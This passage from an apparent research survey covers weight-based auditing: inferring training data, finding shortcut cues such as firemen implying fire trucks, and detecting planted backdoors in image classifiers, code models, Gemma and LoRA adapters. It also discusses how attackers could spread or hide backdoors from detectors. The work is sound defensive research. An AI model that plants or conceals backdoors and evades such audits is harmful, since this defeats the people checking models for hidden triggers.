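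For the language test, Kundu removed the parts of the models that connect internal values to particular characters. Claude could do any calculation on the remaining weights but could not run the models. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, five each for the models trained on English, Python and romanized Japanese. Its answers therefore contained no information about the training data, although an auditor who tested only the English model would have seen a perfect score.

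Claude found some relevant evidence in the weights. It estimated that the Python model used about 75 to 100 distinct character directions, compared with 26 to 38 for the other two, but still concluded that its training text was English. Claude was much better at working out how the models operated than what they had learned from. In the same 15 runs, it always found the attention head that Kundu had measured as copying earlier patterns in the text.

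Claude gave similar default answers in other tests. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and added unused inputs and outputs so that their dimensions would not identify the task. The new dimensions accidentally matched those of LunarLander, a well-known task. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 runs, and its average confidence was about 82% even when it was wrong. With different dimensions, it usually named another task whose dimensions matched. Claude also described handwritten digits in all seven runs on an image generator that had learned to draw circles.

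Some answers did depend on the weights. Claude answered "Pong" in all five main runs on a network trained to play Pong, and in none of the 15 main runs on networks trained on other games. But it relied partly on remembering published lists of what each byte of Pong's memory represents, which would not help with an unfamiliar game.

A high-confidence result from a method that infers training data from a model's weights is weak evidence unless the method gives different results for comparable models trained on different data. Testing the method on untrained networks alone is not a sufficient control. An auditor would also need models with the same architecture and known training data, which may not exist for a large commercial model.

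Claude did better when it had two models to compare. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of small Gemma language models, one of each pair to answer correctly and the other to repeat the user's suggestion. Claude identified the model that repeated suggestions in all six weights-only runs, while Astra had failed in all four attempts at a similar test. Kundu had given Claude the vocabulary and the weights that connect it to the model, which may have made the task easier. Claude also had a one-in-eight chance of getting all three pairs right by guessing.

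### Models trained to read weights

Another approach is to train a model to interpret weights. Kundu cites 2026 work by Kabra and colleagues and by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on training models to read activations or weights. Researchers often use LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a base model, because they can train thousands of them with little compute and know what data each was trained on.

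*W2T* (2026) uses 11,788 adapters, each trained on one photograph of a bird, and labels each adapter with 312 attributes of the photograph. Another collection has 10,000 adapters trained on science questions with different settings, each labelled with its accuracy. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) creates adapters by fine-tuning on 270 questions whose answers all use analogies to a chosen topic.

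When the training data are known, researchers can measure how often a weight-reading model is wrong. This is harder when a general-purpose model reads an unfamiliar network. But recovering a photograph from an adapter trained only on that photograph is much easier than recovering one record from a network trained on millions. A weight-reading model trained on such adapters may also fail on weights that a developer produced in a different way.

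## Finding learned shortcuts in classifier weights

A shortcut should leave a larger trace in a network's weights than a single stored record, because every training example that contains the cue pushes the weights in a similar direction. Two recent methods look for this trace in the last layer of a classifier. One returns the names of possible cues, such as "firemen", and the other tests a cue the auditor already suspects, such as the type of scanner that produced an image.

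### Why validation data can miss a shortcut

Developers often look for shortcuts in a model's mistakes on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. This works only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer on some of those examples. If a validation set contains 100 waterbirds, all on water, and 100 landbirds, all on land, a classifier that recognizes only water can score 100%. If five of the landbirds were standing in the sea, it would get those five wrong, and a tester could notice what they had in common. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so it is unlikely to include rare combinations such as a peafowl next to a group of firemen.

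Searching the training data can show that firemen often appear with fire trucks, but not whether a model has learned to rely on the trucks to recognize firemen. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents BEE (originally WASP), a method intended to detect this reliance from the model's weights.

### How BEE names a cue

BEE relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent inputs so that similar inputs have similar lists. OpenAI's CLIP model embeds images and text in the same space. A linear layer on top of CLIP has one list of weights per class, as long as an embedding, and it favours the class whose weights best match the image. An auditor can therefore compare the weights directly with words. BEE does this in four steps:

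1. It sets the starting weights of each class to the embedding of the class's name.
2. It trains the linear layer on embeddings of the training images and leaves CLIP unchanged.
3. It collects candidate concepts by captioning the training images and extracting key phrases, then removes phrases related to any of the classes.
4. It scores the remaining concepts for each class and keeps the highest.

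The score of concept *c* for class *k* is:

*s*(*k*, *c*) = *w*ₖ · *e*_c − min_j (*w*_j · *e*_c)

Here *w*ₖ is the trained weight vector for class *k*, *e*_c is the embedding of the concept, and their dot product measures how similar they are. The second term is the concept's lowest similarity to any class. Subtracting it lowers the score of concepts that are close to every class.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and its trained weights have these similarities to two concepts:

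| Concept | Fire truck | Peafowl | Lobster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Outdoors | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The two concepts are equally close to "fire truck", but "firemen" scores 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 for that class, while "outdoors" scores 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. To decide how many concepts to keep, BEE ranks them, smooths the scores and draws a straight line from the highest to the lowest. It cuts the list where the scores fall furthest below the line.

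Even small scores can matter, because the classifier multiplies similarities by 100 before converting them into probabilities. On the waterbird task, "forest" scored 0.047 for landbirds. If an input's embedding matched "forest" exactly, that score would make "landbird" about 110 times as probable as "waterbird". Photographs never match a phrase exactly, so the actual effect has to be measured.

The score is computed from the final weights and doesn't account for how much training changed them, so a high score can reflect an association that CLIP already had. For example, if the starting weights for "fire truck" already had a similarity of 0.28 to "firemen", and those for "peafowl" had 0.05, the score would have been 0.23 before any training. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that separating CLIP's associations from those learned from the training data is an open problem. They think the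 training data matter more, because the cues they found on ImageNet also mislead classifiers trained without CLIP.

### Tests on images and clinical notes

For ImageNet, BEE ranked 368,170 candidate concepts. To test three of the results, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 images of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same animal with a suspected cue. They checked the images by hand and found none that showed the class the cue was supposed to suggest.

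| Animal | Added cue | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Labelled as the suggested class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

The last column is the best evidence. The classifier labeled nearly all the peafowl as fire trucks. The added objects could lower accuracy by distracting from the animal, but distraction would not explain that specific error. The other two results are weaker. About half the pictures of Bernese mountain dogs with shrimp received neither the correct label nor "American lobster", so the predicted shortcut explains only part of the drop in accuracy.

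The size of the effect also depends on the images. With 40 pictures generated by ChatGPT-4o, half of them including a firefighter, accuracy on peafowl fell from 100% to 50%, and every wrong prediction was "fire truck". Real news photographs found in a small search gave similar results.

Other ImageNet classifiers varied widely in accuracy on the original peafowl pictures with firemen. AlexNet got 4.6% right, and the best vision transformer got 99.7%. Two published sets of weights for the same architecture, ResNet-50, scored 30.1% and 80.1%. Finding a cue in one classifier is therefore a reason to test others for it, but doesn't show that they rely on it.

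Three chosen examples also don't show how often a highly ranked concept is a false alarm, but a training experiment provides some indirect evidence. Păduraru and colleagues removed every counterexample from the waterbird training data, leaving only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They then trained linear layers with a penalty that kept the weights of both classes equally close to chosen concepts. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 43.2% without the penalty, 46.6% with randomly chosen concepts and 57.9% with BEE's concepts, so the ranking contained useful information. On a set of online comments, the corresponding figures were 18.6%, 19.1% and 31.3%. On photographs of celebrities classified by hair colour, BEE's concepts made almost no difference.

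A classifier trained on clinical notes learned to recognize chest examinations with no abnormal findings. BEE linked "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to the "no finding" class. This matched a pattern in the training data, where notes about healthy patients often mention the examination and notes about ill patients name the disease. The classifier labelled one sentence "no finding" even though the sentence said that both the examination and the radiograph had found signs of disease. Adding "chest examination" to every note had a small average effect, raising recall (the share of a class's cases that the classifier identifies) by 2.1% for "no finding" and lowering it by 2.2% for "finding".

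### What BEE requires and what it misses

BEE requires both weights and data. It needs the class names, the training examples, a list of concepts, a newly trained linear layer and a model that embeds the inputs and text in the same space. An auditor could not apply it directly to a downloaded ResNet-50, because that network has no matching text encoder. The auditor could train a linear layer on CLIP embeddings of the same images, but the ResNet-50 might have learned different cues than that layer did.

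BEE can also name only concepts that are on its list. Captions leave out many details, and pixel-level patterns may disappear in CLIP's embeddings.

The list depends on a judgement about which concepts are irrelevant to the class. Păduraru and colleagues automate this judgement with a language model and WordNet, a database of related words, but the results can be questionable. For the online comments, BEE listed "hate" and "troll" as shortcuts for the "offensive" class, although both words can be genuine evidence that a comment is offensive.

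### Comparing a diagnosis with a scanner

Hospitals often record which scanner produced an image and where. A network's embeddings may contain this information even if the network doesn't use it for diagnosis. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) tries to determine whether the network uses it by comparing the weights of two linear classification heads that share an encoder.

The auditor freezes the encoder and trains a new head to predict the metadata, such as the scanner type, from the embeddings. The auditor then restricts both heads' weights to the main directions in which the embeddings vary. These directions must cover 99% of the variance, and there must be at least 50 of them. If *a* is the resulting weight vector for a diagnosis and *m* is the one for a scanner, their cosine similarity is:

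cos(*a*, *m*) = (*a* · *m*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*m*‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, diagnosis weights of (3, 4) and scanner weights of (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96. With scanner weights of (4, −3), the result is 0.

The first test used a network that identifies the part of a fetus shown in an ultrasound image (head, abdomen, femur or thorax). A new classification head could predict the scanner from this network's embeddings with an AUC of 0.91, but the cosines between body parts and scanners were low. The embeddings therefore contained information about the scanner, but the comparison gave no evidence that the network used it.

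The second test used two training sets, one with a deliberate correlation between body part and scanner. In the balanced set, each body part had 300 images from each of three scanners. In the biased set, about 70% of the images of each body part came from a single scanner. The cosines stayed near zero for the balanced set and rose for the biased one, most of all in a network trained to predict the body part and the metadata together.

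This shows that the method responds to a correlation in the training data. It is weaker evidence that the method detects a shortcut, because the networks identified body parts about equally well whichever training set was used, and only the rise in the cosines suggested that the biased network relied on the shortcut. Testing that network on scans of body parts from the "wrong" scanner and counting its errors would check this directly.

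### The preterm-birth model

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* then examined SA-SonoNet, a published model that predicts preterm birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. The model's prediction aligned moderately with cervical length, the standard clinical sign of risk, and only weakly with scanner type. The paper concludes that the model relies on clinically meaningful features rather than scanner type.

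The prediction also aligned moderately with pixel spacing, an imaging setting, which complicates this conclusion. This alignment could be legitimate, since the model receives the spacing as an input and may need it to judge the size of the cervix, but the cosine doesn't show whether the model uses the spacing this way or as a shortcut.

The prediction also aligned strongly with birth weight, which is plausible because premature babies weigh less. However, the paper dismisses this alignment as meaningless because the birth-weight head had an AUC of only 0.61 and so had learned little about birth weight. A high cosine therefore needs a second check that the metadata head can predict the metadata.

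Like BEE, the method requires both weights and data. It needs images, metadata labels and a newly trained head for each suspected cue. It works with any encoder followed by a linear head and needs no text encoder. It can't find a cue that isn't labelled in the metadata, and it can miss a shortcut that combines several cues non-linearly.

### Whether alignment shows that a model uses a cue

Alignment with a metadata head can be high even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on the metadata. In the biased ultrasound data, a head trained to predict the scanner could do well by recognizing the body part. Its weights would then resemble those of the body-part head, even if the body-part head ignored the scanner. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* acknowledges that a high cosine doesn't show which task depends on the other. Training the scanner head on balanced images should reduce this ambiguity.

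A low cosine between the weights of the scanner and diagnosis heads doesn't rule out a shortcut as the cause of poor performance on a new scanner, although the paper argues that it does. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, *z*₁ = *s* + *a* and *z*₂ = *a*, where *a* depends on the anatomy and *s* is 1 for one scanner and 0 for another. A scanner head with weights (1, −1) computes *z*₁ − *z*₂, which equals *s*. If the diagnosis head has weights (1, 1), its output is *s* + 2*a*. The two weight vectors have a cosine of 0, yet changing the scanner changes every diagnosis score by 1.

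BEE has a similar limitation. Its score measures how the linear layer would respond to the embedding of the word "firemen", but not how far adding firemen to a photograph moves the photograph's embedding in the direction of the word's embedding.

Changing a cue in the input, while keeping everything else as similar as possible, tests more directly whether the classifier's prediction depends on that cue. The peafowl pictures only approximate this test, because adding firemen also changes the composition of the scene. Weight inspection is still useful for deciding which cues to test, since generating 1,000 images for each of 368,170 concepts is infeasible.

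### An output-based alternative

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests text classifiers for shortcuts by editing their inputs, without inspecting the weights. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in both of two separate parts of the data. A second language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and a third checks the result. UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut if the rewriting consistently lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than a minimum amount.

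The main test used MNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, the language model BERT relied on nine and a similar model, RoBERTa, on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though it raised the odds of the "contradiction" label tenfold in the data. A strong correlation in the training data was not enough to show that a model had learned the pattern.

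UNMASK also tested words associated with positive or negative film reviews and found that BERT relied on none of the 13 testable patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words help define the answer. The rewritten reviews had to keep the same sentiment, so the result suggests that BERT could recognize the sentiment without those words. BEE has no comparable check for words such as "hate" in offensive comments.

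In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 6 failed to preserve the correct label. When an example contained several patterns, the language model usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each one contributed. UNMASK also can't find cues that are hard to express as simple programs, such as writing style or topic.

An auditor could use UNMASK on a model whose weights are secret, because it needs only labelled training data and the classifier's output probabilities. Before making any edits, it screens each pattern on examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. This step cannot work if the training data contain no such examples, and in that case BEE has the advantage.

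### Natural trojans and planted triggers

To find out whether natural trojans cause false alarms, Reese and colleagues first looked for common features among the clean models that at least half of the detection teams had wrongly flagged. In some rounds, these models had undergone stronger adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors). In one round of text classifiers, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same set of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Those reviews may have created natural weaknesses in the models, or the detectors may have worked badly on models trained on them. Neither pattern appeared in every round.

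Reese and colleagues then searched clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers for natural weaknesses by optimizing small patches to make the models misread a sign. Some patches on backdoored models succeeded more than 80% of the time, and in many of these cases the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. When the original sign had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger. After excluding the rediscovered triggers, they found similar success rates for clean and backdoored models. They report no remaining small patch on a sign that succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

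Reliability may therefore help distinguish a natural weakness from a planted trigger. But the programme designed its triggers to be reliable, and an attacker could choose a weaker one that looks more like an accident. The test also requires images and many runs of the model, so it does not show that anyone can distinguish the two using only the weights.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's detection scores. However, only one of the 108 clean models in the round they studied had drawn false alarms from at least half of the teams, so the experiment is weak evidence about the rounds in which false alarms were common.

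A third experiment looked for conditions under which a classifier of satellite images made more mistakes. For each type of building, Reese and colleagues compared error rates between two groups of images, such as those taken inside and outside a certain time window:

*z* = (*p* − *p*′) / √[*p*\* (1 − *p*\*) (1/*n* + 1/*n*′)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are the two error rates, *n* and *n*′ are the numbers of images, and *p*\* is the error rate for both groups together. Error rates of 30% and 20% on 1,000 images each would give a *z* of about 5.2. For military facilities, the hour from 8:00 to 9:00 gave a *z* with a magnitude of 14.3, far too large to be a coincidence. But the calculation assumes that time of day is independent of other features, such as location. If satellites pass over different regions at different times, the region could be the cause instead of the hour. Reese and colleagues suggest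 checking whether models with high scores also produce more false alarms, but they have not yet done so.

There is even less evidence for language models. The programme's report describes natural trojans in these models as harder to detect than planted ones, but its experiments involve only planted triggers. One experiment used two versions of Google's Gemma 2 with different trigger words. Attention to each trigger word was higher in the version with that trigger than in the clean model or the other version. The researchers knew which words to examine, but an auditor looking for a natural trojan would not.

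## Backdoor detectors trained on the weights of many models

Researchers who study backdoors have an advantage over those who study shortcuts, because they can plant as many backdoors as they like and know which models contain one. Most weight-based backdoor detectors are trained on collections of clean and backdoored models made this way. One of the simplest needs only the last layer of the model it tests.

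### The final-layer signature

The last layer of a typical image classifier receives a list of features, *z*, and scores each class by taking the dot product of *z* with that class's row of weights and adding a constant, the bias. Fields and colleagues argue that a backdoor tends to raise the average weight in the row of its target class, the class the model assigns to inputs with the trigger.

Their argument follows from how training changes the rows. After each example, row *i* changes by:

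η × (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × *z*

Here η is the learning rate, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the example's label is class *i* and 0 otherwise, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the network gives to class *i*. The term in brackets is positive only for examples labelled *i*. In most image classifiers the features come from a ReLU and are never negative, so a positive term never lowers a weight. The weights in an ordinary row therefore rise on images of its own class and fall on all others. But the attacker has labelled triggered images of every class as the target, so the weights in the target's row also rise on the features of other classes.

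To find such a row, Fields and colleagues average the weights in each row and apply Dixon's Q test for a single outlier:

*Q* = (highest average − second highest) / (highest average − lowest)

Suppose a classifier has eight classes, seven with averages from 0.01 to 0.04 and one with an average of 0.09. *Q* is then 0.05/0.08, or 0.625. With eight classes, a *Q* above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence.

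They tested the method on 174 backdoored and 502 clean classifiers from TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues describe. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The results were worse when the trigger was a photo filter applied to the whole image. At a false positive rate of 9%, the miss rate was 16.3% according to the paper's table but 2% according to its text. They chose these thresholds using the models they were testing, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

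The signature depends on non-negative features and on a trigger that works on images of every class. It can also be too weak to notice. In one age classifier, the backdoor raised the target's average weight, but the weight started so low that the target still did not stand out. Comparing the model with a clean version reveals the increase, but the *Q* test uses only the finished model.

### Where the signature is missing

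The signature was less reliable on a much larger set of models. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied the average-weight test to 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers. Even with a threshold tuned to each combination of dataset and architecture, the test caught 64% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones. Results varied widely between architectures. The test caught every backdoored GoogleNet trained on CIFAR10 or traffic signs, but it caught only 3 of 20 backdoored MNIST networks and wrongly flagged 10 of the 22 clean ones.

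Some backdoors raise the target class's bias instead of its average weight, and others change the spread of its weights. Yu and colleagues therefore calculate up to 62 statistics for each class from the final layer, including the bias, the norm and the similarity to other classes' weights. They average these into one score per class and compare the pattern of scores with the average pattern in clean models. If the two differ enough, the detector flags the model and identifies the highest-scoring class as the target.

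This detector caught 97% of the same backdoored models, falsely flagged two of the 210 clean ones, and took about a millisecond per model. On a larger set it again caught 97%, but it flagged 16 of 382 clean models. The improvement required more information, because Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the statistics and thresholds, which an auditor with a single unfamiliar model could not do. In the most accurate version, they made these choices separately for each combination of dataset and architecture.

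*On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) did not find the signature in backdoored versions of nine pretrained code models that had been trained to find defects in programs or recognize duplicate code. The triggers were renamed variables or lines of code that do nothing. The target class's weights showed no visible shift relative to the other class's, even though most of the triggers worked well.

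Hussain and colleagues suggest that large models spread a backdoor over more weights, and that subtle triggers require smaller changes. However, they found no major shift even when fine-tuning had changed only the final layer, so spreading across layers can't be the whole explanation. Their models also had only two classes, for which *Q* is always 1, so they had to compare plots of the weights instead. According to the literature review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a second study by Hussain's group looked beyond the final layer and found no significant differences in attention weights and biases between clean and poisoned CodeBERT models.

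### Linear weight classification

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* presents a detector that learns which weights matter instead of relying on a theory about one layer. It requires labelled clean and backdoored models with the same architecture as the model under test. The standard version has five steps:

1. It subtracts a reference model. If all the models started as the same pretrained network, subtracting that network's weights leaves only the changes from fine-tuning. (LoRA adapters already consist of such changes.)
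2. It divides each tensor, such as one layer's weight matrix, by the standard deviation of its values.
3. It fits a separate classifier to each tensor and keeps the 25 tensors that best distinguish clean from backdoored models in data held out from the fit.
4. It calculates how well each remaining weight separates the two groups on its own, and keeps the 1,000 weights with AUCs furthest from 0.5. An AUC of 0.1 is as useful as 0.9, since it means that low values indicate a backdoor.
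5. It fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each selected weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model contains a backdoor.

Selecting tensors first prevents the largest ones from dominating. A language model might have 20 million weights in its embedding matrix and 64 in a normalization layer, but those 64 weights could be more informative.

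Subtracting the reference model often helps in practice when combined with normalization. Without the subtraction, the detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in one object-detection test and from 0.97 to 0.90 on question-answering models. Subtraction alone would make no difference to an ideal linear classifier, because it shifts every model by the same amount.

The overall size of the weights is much less informative, even though one might expect a backdoored model to have larger norms because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. In one set of image classifiers, the average Frobenius norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that separating them with a threshold was no better than guessing. A classifier that used each tensor's norm separately was right 64% of the time.

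The detector generally needs about 50 training models, because in a small collection a meaningless weight can separate the backdoored models from the clean ones by chance. With 12 backdoored models and 11 clean ones, the chance that a given meaningless weight separates them perfectly is about 1 in 676,000. In a network with 100 million weights, about 150 would do so by chance, and the fourth step would select them. With 25 models of each kind, the chance for each weight falls to about 1 in 63 trillion.

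### Reordering hidden units

Comparing the same weight across models makes sense only if that weight has the same role in each of them. Consider a network with one input, *x*, and two hidden units:

2 × ReLU(3*x*) + 5 × ReLU(*x*)

Swapping the units gives 5 × ReLU(*x*) + 2 × ReLU(3*x*), which is the same function, but the first layer's weights change from (3, 1) to (1, 3) and the second layer's from (2, 5) to (5, 2). A classifier that relies on the first weight of the first layer would now receive 1 instead of 3. A layer with ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orders, and training from random starting weights is equally likely to produce any of them.

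A simple remedy is to sort the values in each tensor. Both versions of the small network then have the lists (1, 3) and (2, 5), so the classifier compares weights of the same rank. Sorting also discards information about which weights are connected. The network 2 × ReLU(*x*) + 5 × ReLU(3*x*) has the same sorted lists, but it outputs 17 instead of 11 for an input of 1.

The detector's AUC with and without sorting shows both effects:

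| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

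Models fine-tuned from the same network probably keep its units in roughly the same order, so sorting the units removes useful information. But the size of this loss is uncertain. On the programme's test server, the detector scored 0.99 on the street-scene models both with and without sorting. The unsorted version can also work on models that started from random weights, as it scored 1.00 and 0.89 in two rounds of game-playing agents that had all started that way.

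### Results in the TrojAI rounds

TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each with its own task and models. Reese and colleagues give these AUCs for three approaches:

| Round and task | Linear classification | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.86 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
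| 14, game-playing agents | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The weight-statistics detector comes from a team that included Michael Mahoney, who co-developed the theory behind WeightWatcher. It summarizes each layer, or each channel of a layer, with quantities such as the mean, norms, stable rank and largest singular values. Most of these quantities do not depend on the order of the hidden units. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which combinations of them indicate a backdoor. The detector also reached 0.99 in two of three malware-detection rounds, but only 0.72 in the third.

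Another team designed detector networks whose output stays the same if an attacker reorders a model's units. These networks combine the model's weights through totals that do not depend on order, such as sums over rows and columns. In one malware round, a version that used the raw weights scored 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that used histograms of the weights and singular values. But the computation for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit in 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The histogram version scored 0.98 on game-playing agents but 0.68 in round 11, where linear classification scored 0.99.

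Round 13 was difficult because the test models came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers. A change of trigger alone does not necessarily defeat linear classification. In an experiment with small networks that classified clothing, the detector, with sorting, had an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00 when trained on models with one trigger and tested on models with another. Something else about the round 13 models probably contributed to the failure.

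The weight-statistics score of 0.75 shows that the round 13 weights did contain some evidence of the backdoors. Extracting this evidence took about 34 hours for the whole set of models, compared with 9 to 50 minutes in the other rounds.

### Detectors that fit one round

Reese and colleagues also examined whether detectors had learned general signs of backdoors or peculiarities of the models they were trained on. They ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. These detectors used various methods, not only weight analysis. One team's detectors did well in the third round but poorly on models from the second and fourth. Another team's detectors became more general over time, and some of its fourth-round detectors also worked well on the second round's models and reasonably well on the third's.

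In the fourth round, one team's early detectors were very accurate on the training models but poor on the test models. A later version did worse on the training models and better on the test models, which suggests that the early detectors had overfitted. Reese and colleagues found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test models through repeated submissions, because scores on the test models were not much better than scores on a separate hidden set.

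Many detectors still worked when the architecture or source data changed, but they were extremely sensitive to training settings that an auditor may not know, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

### Comparison with trigger inversion

Trigger inversion is a search for an input that activates the backdoor. For images, the method usually adds a pattern to clean inputs and adjusts it until the model changes its answer to a chosen class. If an unusually small or reliable pattern works for one class, the model may contain a backdoor. The search requires the model's weights, data and many runs of the model.

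Inversion can be too slow to use. In round 10, teams had ten minutes to examine each object-detection model, while several existing inversion methods needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, the method that scored 0.93 in round 13, reduced this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising classes and parts of the image. A trained weight-based detector needs only one quick calculation for each new model, but someone first has to train the collection of clean and backdoored models it learns from.

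Trigger inversion also gives better evidence, because it can produce a candidate trigger to test on new inputs. One team therefore suggests using weight analysis to screen many models and trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones.

For large language models, the most successful method reconstructed the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. It tried each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response and looked for continuations that remained unusually probable across many ordinary prompts. It scored 1.00 in the language-model round, but every backdoored model in that round had a trigger that worked more than 95% of the time. The four top-ranked detectors all scored 1.00 in that round, but their scores varied widely on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst did little better than guessing.

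Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially on larger models, where weight analysis weakened. The evidence that model size caused this weakening is only suggestive. With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, weight-based detection became less accurate as models grew. But larger models also have more features, so the detector needs more training models, and some architectures may reveal backdoors more clearly than others. The chapter on weight analysis gives no scores for large language models.

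### Why weight-based detectors fail

When a detector scores low, the weights may lack evidence of a backdoor, or the detector may have learned to look for the wrong thing. If the reference models are too few or too different, a better set can help. In a round of language tasks, linear classification had only about 23 training models for each combination of task and architecture, and many of its classifiers did poorly. Adding the test models raised this to about 90, and every classifier then scored at least 0.6 on the remaining models, averaging 0.77. A detector trained on many models can still be wrong if those models differ from the one under test, or if natural trojans make some clean models look backdoored.

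A large model can also make a backdoor harder to detect by spreading it over many weights. Suppose a trigger has to raise the target's score by 10, and each feature it activates has a value of 1. If the backdoor uses one weight, that weight has to increase by 10. If it uses 10,000 weights, each has to increase by only 0.001, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A large model with a simple task has many spare weights that could share the change. On question answering, the hardest of the language tasks, linear classification did better on the smaller models Electra and DistilBERT than on RoBERTa, which fits this explanation. More reference models could reveal small, consistent shifts, but larger networks also contain more weights that appear informative by chance. Developers could make detection easier by using models no larger than their tasks require.

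Deliberate concealment is harder to overcome, because an attacker who knows what a detector measures can try to hide it. Reese and colleagues also cite a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors.

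## What fine-tuning leaves in the weights

Many of the language models that people download are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. If an attacker added a backdoor during fine-tuning, an auditor can subtract the base model's weights and examine only the difference:

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base)

Morris and colleagues used the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' weights to find substitutes for the fine-tuning data. This difference contains only what fine-tuning changed, so it doesn't reveal faults the base model already had, such as a memorized novel.

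### Why subtraction helps

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that statistics of the whole matrix barely change. If the largest singular value of a base matrix is 50 and that of the update is 0.5, each singular value of the fine-tuned matrix is within 0.5 of the corresponding one in the base matrix, however much the model's behaviour has changed. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports that the singular values of most models hardly changed after fine-tuning.

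Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, shows that this stability can be misleading. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, changed the effective rank of its full weights (an estimate of how many directions a matrix uses) by only 0.13%. Adding random numbers of the same overall size changed it by only 0.5%, but reduced the model's accuracy on mathematical word problems from 59.5% to about 5%.

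Subtracting a base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights isolates the fine-tuning update only if the base is the right one. Altaf found that a released fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base, so the two were unrelated. Another published checkpoint had a similarity of 0.995 with the fine-tuned model and was probably its true parent. The difference from the wrong base still looked like a fine-tuning update, with a stable rank of 0.077 of the maximum, compared with 0.080 for the real update and 0.336 for random numbers. An auditor should therefore check the cosine similarity before interpreting a difference.

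### Screening LoRA adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the base model unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is the update:

Δ*W* = *BA*

If the weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is set to 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix, and the update has at most 16 non-zero singular values. Developers share these small matrices as files called adapters.

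Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, propose that a backdoor tends to concentrate an update in a few directions, because it teaches the model a simple rule linking a trigger to a response. Their detector calculates five statistics for an update with singular values σ₁ to σᵣ, in descending order:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
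- the Frobenius norm
- the concentration, *E* = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)
- the entropy, *H* = −(π₁ ln π₁ + … + πᵣ ln πᵣ), where πᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the update's entries

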